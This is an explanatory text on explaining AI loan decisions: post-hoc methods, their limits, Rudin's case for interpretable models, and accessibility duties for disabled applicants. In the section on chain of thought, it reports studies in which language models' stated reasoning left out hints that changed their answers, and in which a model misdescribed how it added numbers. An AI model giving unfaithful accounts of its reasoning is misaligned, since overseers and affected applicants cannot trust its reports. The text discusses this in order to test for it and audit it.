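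This measure fails for missed payments. Most applicants have none, so the median deviation is zero and the software would have to divide by zero. The lender must choose another scale, and that choice determines whether the missed payment appears in the letter. Wachter and colleagues recognise that the smallest change isn't always the most helpful and suggest offering several different changes.

Anyone with the model can check a counterfactual in a single run, which is a clear advantage over LIME and SHAP. But the counterfactual holds only if all other inputs stay the same. If Ana pays off a debt from her savings, her account balance changes too, and the predictor uses both.

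### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what the model computed. If the predictor refused Ana because of a feature of her spending, a letter that blames her missed payment is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. Some researchers define the word differently. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the true relationships in the data. The two definitions give different answers when a model has learned something false. If a careless broker's errors in the data led the predictor to penalize short job histories, an explanation that cites a short job history would accurately describe the model but not who repays.

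Testing whether an explanation is faithful is easiest when the model's true reasons are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any one review. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the classifiers used. This is good evidence that LIME works on such models, but people could read those models without it. Nobody has a list of the true reasons for the 800 trees to compare an explanation against.

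In practice, data scientists often compare one method with another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who regularly used such methods, and 21 had often seen them give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The paper defines measures of disagreement based on their complaints. Suppose LIME lists Ana's top three factors as missed payment, debts and overdrafts, while SHAP lists missed payment, time in job and debts. Feature agreement is 67% because the lists share two of three factors, and rank agreement is 33% because only missed payment has the same rank in both.

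Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, participants either fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

LIME and SHAP can both be faithful to the model even when they disagree, because LIME estimates how the output changes near Ana's application, while SHAP divides up the difference between her output and the average applicant's. But switching methods can change the principal reason in the letter, just as switching comparison groups did with the points score.

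### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A positive SHAP value for debt does not necessarily mean that lowering the debt would lower the risk, though that is a natural reading. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, under three conditions, this inference can be no better than guessing.

The method must be complete and linear. It is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction for a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method common for neural networks, meet both requirements, but LIME is not covered.

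The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks can do this. Finally, the baseline must include some examples outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which it almost always does.

Under these conditions, take any two ways the model might behave near the case, such as rising or falling with debt. Any test that tries to tell them apart from the attribution alone satisfies

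specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the guaranteed rate of correct answers when the model behaves in the first way, and sensitivity is the guaranteed rate when it behaves in the second. A coin toss gets 50% on both, and no test based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

A SHAP value doesn't show how a prediction would change if the input changed, even in a model with only one input. In that case, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two models both predict a 9% risk for an applicant whose debts take 30% of their income, and both average 6% over all applicants. Around that 30% level, the predicted risk rises with debt in one model and falls in the other. SHAP assigns debt +3 percentage points in both, yet paying off a little debt would lower the applicant's predicted risk in one model and raise it in the other. SHAP can't distinguish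 the two because it combines each model's behavior near the applicant's debt level with its behavior far from it.

The theorem concerns guarantees over all models in a rich class, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads about every model. For a linear model, SHAP gives the correct direction. The theorem as stated also doesn't cover the lender's predictor, because trees produce steps rather than sloping lines, although the one-input example works just as well with steps.

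Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

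Their alternative is to test the model directly. To find out whether lower debts would help Ana, the lender can run her application eleven times, with debt shares from 25% to 35% in one-point steps. More demanding questions take more runs. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs can show whether a small change in ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The lender could do that for a disputed case, though perhaps not for every refusal.

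### Equally accurate models that give different reasons

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one model, and the lender could have ended up with a different one. Training usually involves some randomness, and many models may predict almost equally well.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can always be faithful, stable (unchanged by retraining) and complete (without ties) when features are strongly correlated. Suppose salary and bonus rise and fall together, and one of two equally good models relies more on salary and the other more on bonus. A faithful ranking must put salary first for one model and bonus first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking can't place the two features equal.

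In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications, five correlated kinds of income and 25 models, 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants got a different top reason for refusal depending on which model the researchers used. The most common switch, between salary and bonus, would disappear if the lender reported "income" as one factor. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting correlated features as a group.

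The problem doesn't arise in every dataset. The same researchers found no unstable pair in data on 32,581 real loans from the American company Lending Club, because the correlated features differed clearly in importance. But in a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose order of importance flipped in more than a tenth of the retrained models.

Li gives a milder example with simulated credit scores. The scores follow a known formula with four factors, and five types of model learned it with low error. Their SHAP values differed, but all five put the same two factors first and second. Only the two least important factors, which are almost equal in the formula, changed places. Models can agree much less about feature importance in complex tasks. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a car's actions from traffic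 scenes. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings of the features, agreement was 0.32 among 100 similarly accurate tree models and 0.07 among 32 neural networks.

These differences undermine the claim that the reason given in the letter is why this applicant is a bad risk. They don't show that SHAP misdescribed any of the models, because the models may use different features.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the SHAP values of 25 or more models. In their loan simulation, this gave every applicant a stable top reason, with ties in 12.3% of cases. But if a single model refused an applicant, an average over 25 models also reflects 24 that played no part in the decision. The lender can avoid this mismatch by making the decision with the average prediction of all 25 models. The explanation would then match the system that decided, because the SHAP values for the average of several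 models are the average of their SHAP values.

### Testing explanations without a known answer

When engineers can't say what a program should output, they sometimes use metamorphic testing, which checks how its outputs relate to each other. For example, a route planner should find the same shortest distance from A to B as from B to A on two-way roads. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applies this method to explanations.

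They used two public datasets, California Housing (20,640 records, 8 features, house values) and Wine Quality (1,599 red wines, 11 chemical features, quality scores). From 85 trained models per dataset, they kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 for housing and 27 for wine. They explained predictions with SHAP and LIME, nudged individual features and counted how often an expected relation failed:

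| Expected relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, nudging it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
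| Features with almost no attribution have almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explanations were fairly good at separating the most important feature from the least important. The sizes of the attributions were much less reliable, and more than a quarter of the features marked as negligible still noticeably changed a prediction or an explanation. Wrongly marking features as negligible may be the most serious failure for a refusal letter, because the applicant never hears about them. The high rates in the third row come from few comparisons, since the top features differed in at most 12% of model pairs.

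Spieker and colleagues tested only 50 cases per dataset and warn that a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explanation method failed. With SHAP, a violation can occur even when the values are correct. Suppose a linear model gives two features the same weight, and an applicant is ten units above average on one and one unit above on the other. The correct SHAP values differ by a factor of ten, but changing either feature by the same small amount has the same effect on the model's output. The test in the last row would count this as a violation. An applicant shouldn't read these values as advice on what to change, but the violation doesn't show that SHAP miscalculated them.

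### Useful without being complete

Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that an explanation can help someone find a fault or challenge a decision even if it doesn't fully describe the model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by deliberately training a bad image classifier. Every wolf in its 20 training photos stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

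The reply is strong for debugging because the explanation only has to suggest what to test next. An engineer who suspects that the classifier relies on snow can test it on photos of huskies in snow, and loses only an hour if the suspicion is wrong. Contesting a decision can work the same way. If SHAP points to a missed payment that Ana actually made on time, she can ask for a correction and a new decision, whatever other factors affected the prediction.

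An explanation is weaker evidence when a lender uses it to clear a model than when an engineer uses it to find suspicious features to investigate, because it may miss some. An auditor who sees no trace of sex or ethnic origin in a list of top factors shouldn't conclude that the model ignores them, especially since other inputs can stand in for them.

Li goes further, arguing that explanations should be judged by whether they improve predictions. In Li's system, language models write a set of explanations, use them to predict, and revise them when the predictions are wrong. This could produce a better model of who repays loans. But if a lender has already refused Ana a loan using its old predictor, it owes her the reasons for that predictor's output, and a more accurate theory of default doesn't provide them.

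### Does a language model's stated reasoning match its computation?

The lender's agent needs no extra software to produce reasons, because it writes them itself. Many current language models also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. This text may be an unreliable record of the computation, because the model generates it like any other text and nothing in ordinary training ensures that it includes everything that affected the answer.

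Researchers use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer D. If the model changes its answer to D, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

In January 2025, James Chua and Owain Evans reported that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a hint in its prompt 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this kind of reasoning training. Later that year, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The difference between DeepSeek-R1's two rates shows how much the result depends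 on the hint. Longer reasoning did not guarantee disclosure either, as Claude's chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

These tests may be harsher than many real tasks. A model can copy a hinted answer without any intermediate work, so it has little need to write the hint down. The evaluation organisation METR found in August 2025 that when using a hint required several steps of calculation, models almost always showed those steps. In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI compared a wider range of models and tasks and concluded that most models' reasoning was fairly but not perfectly informative about what influenced their behaviour, and that longer reasoning was generally more informative.

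Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, and the rates found, whether low or reassuring, do not necessarily apply to them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, still consider it a basic weakness that a chain of thought can give a plausible reason unrelated to the computation that produced the answer. A lender therefore has to test the version it uses. It could add an irrelevant note, such as "the branch manager expects a refusal", to 200 old applications. If the note reverses 40 decisions and the agent's reasons mention it in 14 of them, the agent has disclosed the note's influence in 35% of the reversed decisions. More urgently, the lender would learn that an irrelevant note can change a fifth of its decisions. Some suppliers show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, which can omit influences that the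 full reasoning mentions.

### Looking at internal features

Researchers with access to a language model's parameters can examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, instead of relying on its written reasons. They can use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from those numbers. A probe might detect from the agent's activations that Carla's covering letter mentions her blindness. Madsen and colleagues point out that this shows the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The agent's decision may still have depended only on her four months in the job.

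A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. They then test whether the feature affects the model's output by strengthening or suppressing it.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas were active before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a probe provides, because the intervention changed the result in the predicted way.

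The same study found that the model's explanation of how it added two numbers did not match its actual computation. To add 36 and 59, the model combined one path that estimated the sum with another that worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

Tracing a model's internal features is still far from a routine check on loan decisions. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The rewritten activations don't capture everything in the originals, and people guess what each feature represents from examples. Suppressing a feature can also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. A lender that rents its model usually can't use these methods at all.

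Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, want to build the explanation into training instead. Their language model Steerling-8B passes its computation through a layer of labelled concepts shortly before it chooses each token. Each token's score is then the exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder. This removes doubt about the arithmetic in that last step, but leaves open whether a concept labelled "financial hardship" means what a loan officer would take it to mean, how much of the decision comes from the remainder, and why the earlier layers activated the concept.

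### Tests before accepting an explanation as evidence

An assessor doesn't have to accept or reject post-hoc explanations in general. They can ask the lender to show that its method works on its own system:

| Test | What the assessor does | What counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Runs the method on a model with known reasons, such as the points score | It names the wrong factors |
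| Repetition | Explains the same decision again with a new random seed | The top reason changes |
| Direct query | Changes the named factor in the archived model, then factors the letter leaves out | The named factor hardly matters, or an unnamed one matters more |
| Shuffled outcomes | Trains a copy on data in which the defaults are assigned at random | The explanation stays much the same |
| Retraining | Trains several models on the same data with different seeds | The top reason changes while accuracy doesn't |
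| Inserted hint | Adds an irrelevant hint to files the agent reads | The decision changes, but the stated reasons omit the hint |

The shuffled-outcomes test comes from a 2018 study by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. They found that some popular methods for explaining image classifiers produced similar pictures whether or not the classifier had learned anything real. The pictures traced the outlines of objects in the image, and people easily mistook these outlines for explanations of the model's decisions.

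For the retraining test, Caraker and colleagues suggest training five models and dividing the average gap between two features' attributions by its standard error. Suppose the attribution for salary exceeds that for bonus by 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 percentage points in the five models. The average is 0.06 and the standard error about 0.09, so the ratio is 0.65, below their threshold of 1.96. The lender should then report the two features as tied and may not present their order as a fact about the applicant, though a letter that fails this test can still be faithful to the model in service.

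The lender should also commit to a method, baseline and neighbourhood size before it sees any results. Otherwise it could try many combinations and submit the one that produces the most acceptable reasons. The assessor, not the lender, should select the test cases.

The direct query is the most informative of these tests for a refused applicant, because it checks the claim in the letter against the model that made the decision. The claim about Ana's missed payment passes, since her risk falls below the limit without it. But changing one input at a time can miss a reason that is recorded in more than one input. If a missed payment appears in both the credit register and the bank statements, deleting only one entry may change nothing, so the assessor has to remove both together. With 300 inputs, a computer can test all 44,850 pairs for one application. There are about 4.5 million groups of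 three, so to test groups larger than pairs, the assessor needs to know which inputs record the same event.

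## Accessibility: systems and explanations that everyone can use

A refusal letter that passes all of these tests is still useless to Carla if the lender sends it as a scanned image, because her screen reader has no text to read aloud. The letter then fails the requirement of accessibility. The glossary of the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), the checklist that followed the 2019 guidelines, defines accessibility as the extent to which people from "a population with the widest range of user needs, characteristics and capabilities" can use a system to achieve their goals. This includes use through assistive technology, such as screen readers, screen magnifiers and voice input software.

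Under the guidelines, developers should also consider universal design, which means planning from the start for the widest possible range of users instead of building for a typical user and adapting the product later. For example, a lender would design its loan form to work with a mouse, a keyboard, a screen reader or speech, instead of relying on a separate phone line for blind applicants. The phone line is still useful while the form is inaccessible to them.

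In everyday speech, "accessible" can also mean affordable or easy to read. When Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected accessibility instructions for AI coding tools in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, they had to exclude files with phrases like "accessible pricing". A screen-reader user can't use a banking app with unlabelled buttons, even if the app is free. Plain language is more closely related to accessibility than price is, because long sentences and legal terms are a barrier for some people with cognitive disabilities. But a plainly written letter doesn't help a screen-reader user if it arrives as an image.

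### Interface, performance and explanation

A system can shut disabled people out through its interface, through the model's errors or through the form of its explanations. Suppose the lender's agent also takes applications by phone, and David, a fourth fictional applicant, has cerebral palsy that affects his speech:

| Place of failure | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Carla's screen reader announces the income field only as "edit text" | Blind applicants fill in the form |
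| Model performance | David says "four years" and the agent records "four months" | Compare error rates for people with and without impaired speech |
| Explanation | Carla's letter gives the reasons as a bar chart | Blind applicants name the deciding factor |

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. The lender could use the same web form with all four designs, so the choice between rules, points score, predictor and agent has little effect on the interface. That choice affects performance and explanation much more.

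### The legal duties

Under Article 16 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must ensure that their systems meet the accessibility requirements of two directives. *Directive (EU) 2016/2102* (2016) covers the websites and mobile apps of public bodies. *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), known as the European Accessibility Act, covers a list of products and services that businesses sell to consumers, including banking services such as consumer loans. For banking, it limits the language to level B2 (upper intermediate) on the Council of Europe's scale.

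The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025, about 29 months before Article 16 starts to apply to credit scoring. It applies whatever technology the lender uses, so using the three hand-written rules doesn't exempt the lender, even though those rules may fall outside the AI Act. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover are exempt. Others need not meet a requirement if they document that it would impose a disproportionate burden.

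Article 16 adds a duty for the company that develops the scoring system, which may not be the lender. It is less clear whether the article protects a blind loan officer who has to use that system, because the two directives mainly concern services to the public.

The technical detail is in the European standard EN 301 549. It covers websites, apps, documents, self-service machines and communication by voice, video and text, according to the European Disability Forum's *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out*. A new version, V4.1.1, appeared on 2 September 2026. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) describes it as the first version developed with the European Accessibility Act in mind, and expects the Commission to cite it in the Official Journal on 16 December 2026. Companies that follow it will then be presumed to conform to both directives. Until then, the 2021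 version remains in force. Private lenders have therefore had to comply for more than 17 months without a harmonised standard written for their duties.

For web pages, the standard relies on the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). WCAG consists of numbered success criteria at three levels, and the new EN 301 549 requires the 55 criteria at levels A and AA of WCAG 2.2. The 2021 version used WCAG 2.1. Luken (2026), in *EN 301 549 v4.1.1 is final!*, lists six additions, several of which would affect a loan form. The form mustn't make Carla retype her address when it could fill the address in or let her select it. A login that tests memory or puzzle-solving needs an alternative. Buttons must measure at least 24 by 24 CSS pixels, with some exceptions. Luken, who works for the accessibility company Deque, warns that meeting WCAG alone isn't enough, because the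 standard also covers other features, such as real-time text during calls.

None of this sets a maximum error rate for a speech recogniser. EN 301 549 instead requires a way to operate the product without speaking. David could use the web form, but the lender could meet that requirement even if its phone service failed to recognise his speech.

### What software can check

Some WCAG criteria are simple calculations. The contrast between text and background is

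contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Normal-sized text needs a ratio of at least 4.5. Grey text with a luminance of 0.25 on a white page has a ratio of 1.05/0.30 = 3.5 and fails. At a luminance of 0.18 the ratio is about 4.6, so the text passes.

Other criteria require judgement, and software can check only part of them:

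| Criterion | What software can find | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Text alternatives for images | An image without one | Whether the text gives the same information as the image |
| Names of form fields | A field without a name | Whether "amount" means the loan or the income |
| Keyboard use | Some controls that the keyboard can't reach | Whether someone can complete the whole application without a mouse |
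| Error messages | Some messages that a screen reader would miss | Whether the applicant can tell what to correct |

An expert without a disability can make many of these judgements, but disabled testers find problems that no criterion covers. In a 2012 study by Christopher Power and colleagues, 32 blind people used 16 websites, and the criteria of the older WCAG 2.0 covered only about half of the problems they met. Language models may bring automated checks closer to expert review. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) cites earlier research showing that they detect problems rule-based checkers cannot, though inconsistently.

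Small samples limit these tests too. If 20 screen-reader users all finish the lender's form, up to 14% of such users might still fail.

### Websites written by coding agents

More and more developers let language models write interfaces. Huq and colleagues had coding agents build 90 websites from descriptions that never mentioned accessibility. Each site was a course catalogue, a meal planner with many forms, or a travel journal with charts. The agents were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, running models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. A script then worked through each site as a user would, while three automatic checkers examined the pages.

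None of the 90 sites was fully accessible. Each had between 2 and 425 faulty elements, with an average of 80. All 90 had text with too little contrast. In 27 of the 30 meal planners, form fields lacked reliable names or labels, the fault that would stop Carla at the income field. But 80 of the 90 sites passed every functional test, so a developer who tested only the functions would have missed these faults. The agents' reasoning was readable in 81 runs and mentioned accessibility in 39 of them, but no agent ran an accessibility check.

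The sites still averaged 88 out of 100 on the researchers' accessibility score, which is 100 minus the average of the percentage of elements with faults and the percentage of criteria breached. A site can score high on this measure even if a fault prevents some people from using it. Suppose a loan form has 200 elements and its only fault is that the keyboard can't reach the "submit" button. If the checkers cover 25 criteria, the form scores 97.8 even though people who rely on a keyboard can't apply.

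Three blind testers tried one site from each project:

| Website | Faulty elements found by software | Problems reported by the three testers |
|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4, 2 and 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 10, 7 and 5 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2, 2 and 3 |

The travel journal had the most faults but gave the testers the least trouble. This may be partly because low contrast, by far the most common fault across the 90 sites, doesn't affect people who can't see the text. It greatly affects people with low vision, so three blind testers can't represent all disabled users.

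The researchers rebuilt 24 of the sites after giving the agents a file of general accessibility guidance. The average score rose from 88 to 92, but no site became fully accessible, and the score for working functions fell by 19 points. A lender that adds such guidance has to retest the form's functions as well as its accessibility.

### Speech recognition

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate:

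WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number the person said. If David says "I have not missed a payment" and the software writes "I have missed a payment", it has left out one word of six, which gives an error rate of 17% but reverses the meaning of the sentence.

*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives two real transcripts of a speaker who said "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", with one of the five words wrong (a 20% error rate). Another wrote "how to spell exercise", with one word replaced and one missing (40%), but kept the meaning much better. A lender that wants correct applications should therefore also measure how often the three facts it needs are transcribed correctly.

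Good speech recognition systems have word error rates below 5% on typical speech. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on 732 recordings from eight people with dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by impaired muscle control. Error rates were 1% to 8% for mild dysarthria, 18% to 32% for moderate and 52% to 69% for severe. Under default settings, services built on language models, which might have guessed unclear words from context, did no better on severe dysarthria than conventional ones. The tests date from September 2025 and included only two speakers with mild dysarthria, two with moderate and four with severe, so they give only a rough estimate of the gap.

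Training on suitable recordings reduces the gap. The Speech Accessibility Project collects speech from people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and stroke, and runs competitions that test systems on speakers absent from the training data. In the 2025 competition, the best team reached a word error rate of 8.1%, against 17.8% for an unadapted model. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) reports 11.7% in the next competition, against a baseline of 21.5%. The two years' results aren't directly comparable because the mix of speakers changed. People with Parkinson's disease supplied about three quarters of the test speech in 2025 but were only 13 of the 193 test speakers in 2026, and the other conditions are often harder for the software.

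Nguyen and colleagues also compared a model before and after such training on 124 new speakers, using sentences absent from its training data. They grouped the speakers by how many characters Whisper, a widely used recogniser, got wrong:

| Whisper's character error rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5% to 15% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% to 30% | 17.0% | 10.9% |
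| 30% or more | 51.9% | 30.6% |

Recognition improved most for the speakers who were hardest to recognize, but the software still got nearly a third of their characters wrong. On new speakers, the trained model's character error rate was 2.6% for sentences that appeared in its training data and 6.4% for others. A supplier that tests with sentences from the training data can therefore advertise a lower error rate than real callers will experience.

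Adapting a speech recognition model to one person can improve its accuracy further. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, trained Whisper on a few hundred recordings of his own voice. This cut the word error rate on 100 new utterances from 30% to 12%, as reported in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026). He then built a phone app that repeats what he says in a synthetic voice. Training and recognition run on his own equipment, so no recordings leave it. The result covers only one speaker, who had the skills to build the system, but he and Lobo have published the method for others to copy.

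### Image descriptions

Many blind people use apps in which an AI model describes photographs. The descriptions are less accurate when a picture is blurred or cut off, which is hard to notice for someone who can't see the screen. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) tested descriptions of household products. The best model identified 98% of products in photographs without quality problems but only 75% in photographs with them. Tests that used only clear pictures would have missed most of the errors that blind users get.

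*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) reports on 20 blind and low-vision people who spent two weeks using an app that describes images with a multimodal large language model. The app answered about 22% of their follow-up questions wrongly and declined to answer about 11%. The researchers graded its descriptions by counting errors. One description placed a traveller at seat 12B when the picture showed the overhead bin for row 13. It sounded as confident as a correct description, and following it would lead the traveller to the wrong row.

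A sighted user can compare an AI's description of a picture with the picture itself. *The Perceptual Gap* (2026) examines how people can contest an AI's errors when they can't perceive what it was describing. The usual explanations don't help, since an image that highlights the pixels behind an answer is also visual. If the lender has applicants photograph their payslips, Carla may not know that the agent misread hers. The lender can avoid this by accepting the original digital file, which her screen reader can read, and by reading the extracted figures back to her before it decides.

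### A bar chart read aloud

Suppose the opaque predictor refused Carla at an estimated risk of 11.5%, against an average of 6%. The lender explains the difference with a chart of feature contributions, in percentage points:

| Factor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Four months in current job | +4.0 |
| Low savings | +1.5 |
| New customer of her bank | +0.9 |
| No missed payments | −0.8 |
| Low debt payments | −0.7 |
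| 295 other inputs | +0.6 |

If the chart is a picture without a text alternative, Carla's screen reader may read out only "image" or a file name. If a developer adds the text "Bar chart of factors in your decision", an automatic checker reports no fault, but Carla still doesn't learn what the factors were. Even when the screen reader reads out every bar, she has to remember the numbers to compare them, while a sighted applicant can see the longest bar at a glance. Many colour-blind applicants would also struggle to tell red bars from green ones without plus and minus signs. The coding agents had trouble with charts too, with defects in 25 of the 30 travel journals.

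A short text would serve her better: "Our estimate of your risk was 11.5%, and our limit is 8%. The main reason is that you have been in your job for four months. With a year in the job and everything else unchanged, the estimate would have been 7.7%." She hears the most important fact early and can stop there. The last sentence comes from rerunning the model with a changed input, so she also learns how that change would affect the estimate, which she can't reliably work out from the contributions. For readers who want more, the lender can add the full figures as a real table with row and column headings, which screen reader users can move through cell by cell.

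There is little research on the accessibility of AI explanations. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies of explainable AI and found that they rarely included disabled users and mostly used visual explanations. Its preliminary tests suggest that non-visual users understand simplified explanations better than detailed ones. It also concludes that explanations should come in more than one form, so a short text explanation shouldn't replace a chart for people who prefer the chart.

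Interpretable models make this easier, because three rules or three rows of points fit into a few sentences, but they don't guarantee it. Developers often present a decision tree as a diagram, which is as useless to Carla as the bar chart until someone writes out her path through the tree as a list of conditions.

### Opaque tools and rare users

Accessibility complicates the case for interpretable models. Engineers never managed to write rules that could transcribe ordinary speech well or describe an arbitrary photograph. Large learned models now do both, and they caption videos for deaf people. A general ban on opaque models would take these tools away from people who have no good substitute.

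The same models have the highest error rates for people who are rare in their training data, and average accuracy hides this. Suppose 1% of the lender's callers have severely impaired speech and a word error rate of 60%, while everyone else has a rate of 4%. If all callers speak the same number of words, the overall rate is 4.56%, which looks excellent. Halving the errors for the 1% lowers the overall rate by 0.3 percentage points, while cutting everyone else's errors by just a tenth lowers it by 0.4. A developer who works only on the average will therefore neglect David, and a standard meant to prevent this has to set a separate error limit for speakers like him.

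Hand-written rules can also disadvantage disabled people. The lender's rule against applicants with less than six months in their job affects people who have just returned to work after long medical treatment. But anyone can read the rule and object to it, and the lender can add an exception the same day. In the predictor, frequent taxi fares or gaps in salary payments might cause a similar disadvantage, with the effect spread over many of the 300 inputs. The lender would have trouble measuring this effect, because EU law gives health data special protection and most lenders don't record who is disabled.

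For the agent, the lender can reuse the inserted-hint test by adding "I use a screen reader" to old covering letters and checking whether the decisions change.

The lender can handle David's phone call without using an opaque model to make the loan decision. As with Ana's documents, it can use the speech recogniser only to extract the three facts and base the decision on the points score. David hears the facts read back and can correct them by voice or keypad. He knows how long he has had his job, so he can catch the recogniser's mistakes without understanding how it works, but he could not check a predicted risk of default this way.

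## Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

A lender that uses the points score can tell Ana exactly why it refused her, but the score's three rows may predict defaults less accurately than 800 trees that use 300 inputs. If so, the lender loses money and refuses more people who would have repaid. Many engineers assume that this trade-off exists. The best-known critic of that assumption is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University.

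### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, such as bail or medical treatment. The argument has three premises:

1. Post-hoc explanations of opaque models aren't faithful.
2. Interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones.
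3. When the stakes are high, people must be able to see a model's errors.

If all three hold, an opaque model with an explanation attached hides its mistakes and offers no extra accuracy in return.

One argument against post-hoc explanations is that any explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it. Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can rely on different factors. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica included race in its model and accused COMPAS of depending on it. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only facts that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

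This reasoning rules out a short, complete account of the whole model, but a statement about one decision can still be true. For example, the lender can rerun its predictor to confirm that Ana's risk would have been 7.4% without the missed payment. The premise is a good warning because LIME and SHAP often disagree, but it doesn't hold in every case.

The premise about visible errors is well supported. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file (1 − 0.99^130), compared with 3% if the model used only the three facts in the lender's points score. A judge who could read the model would also notice that, as Rudin reports, it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Readable models can also expose false patterns in the data, as when one rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk.

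People don't always notice a model's errors, even when they can see how it works. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants who saw a model's workings were worse at spotting its large mistakes. Seeing the workings probably helps an auditor who has a week to review a model more than a loan officer who has a few seconds to make a decision.

If an interpretable model predicts as well as an opaque one, even a modest benefit from seeing how it works is enough to justify it. If it predicts much worse, the lender has to weigh that benefit against the lost accuracy.

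### Why noise favours simple models

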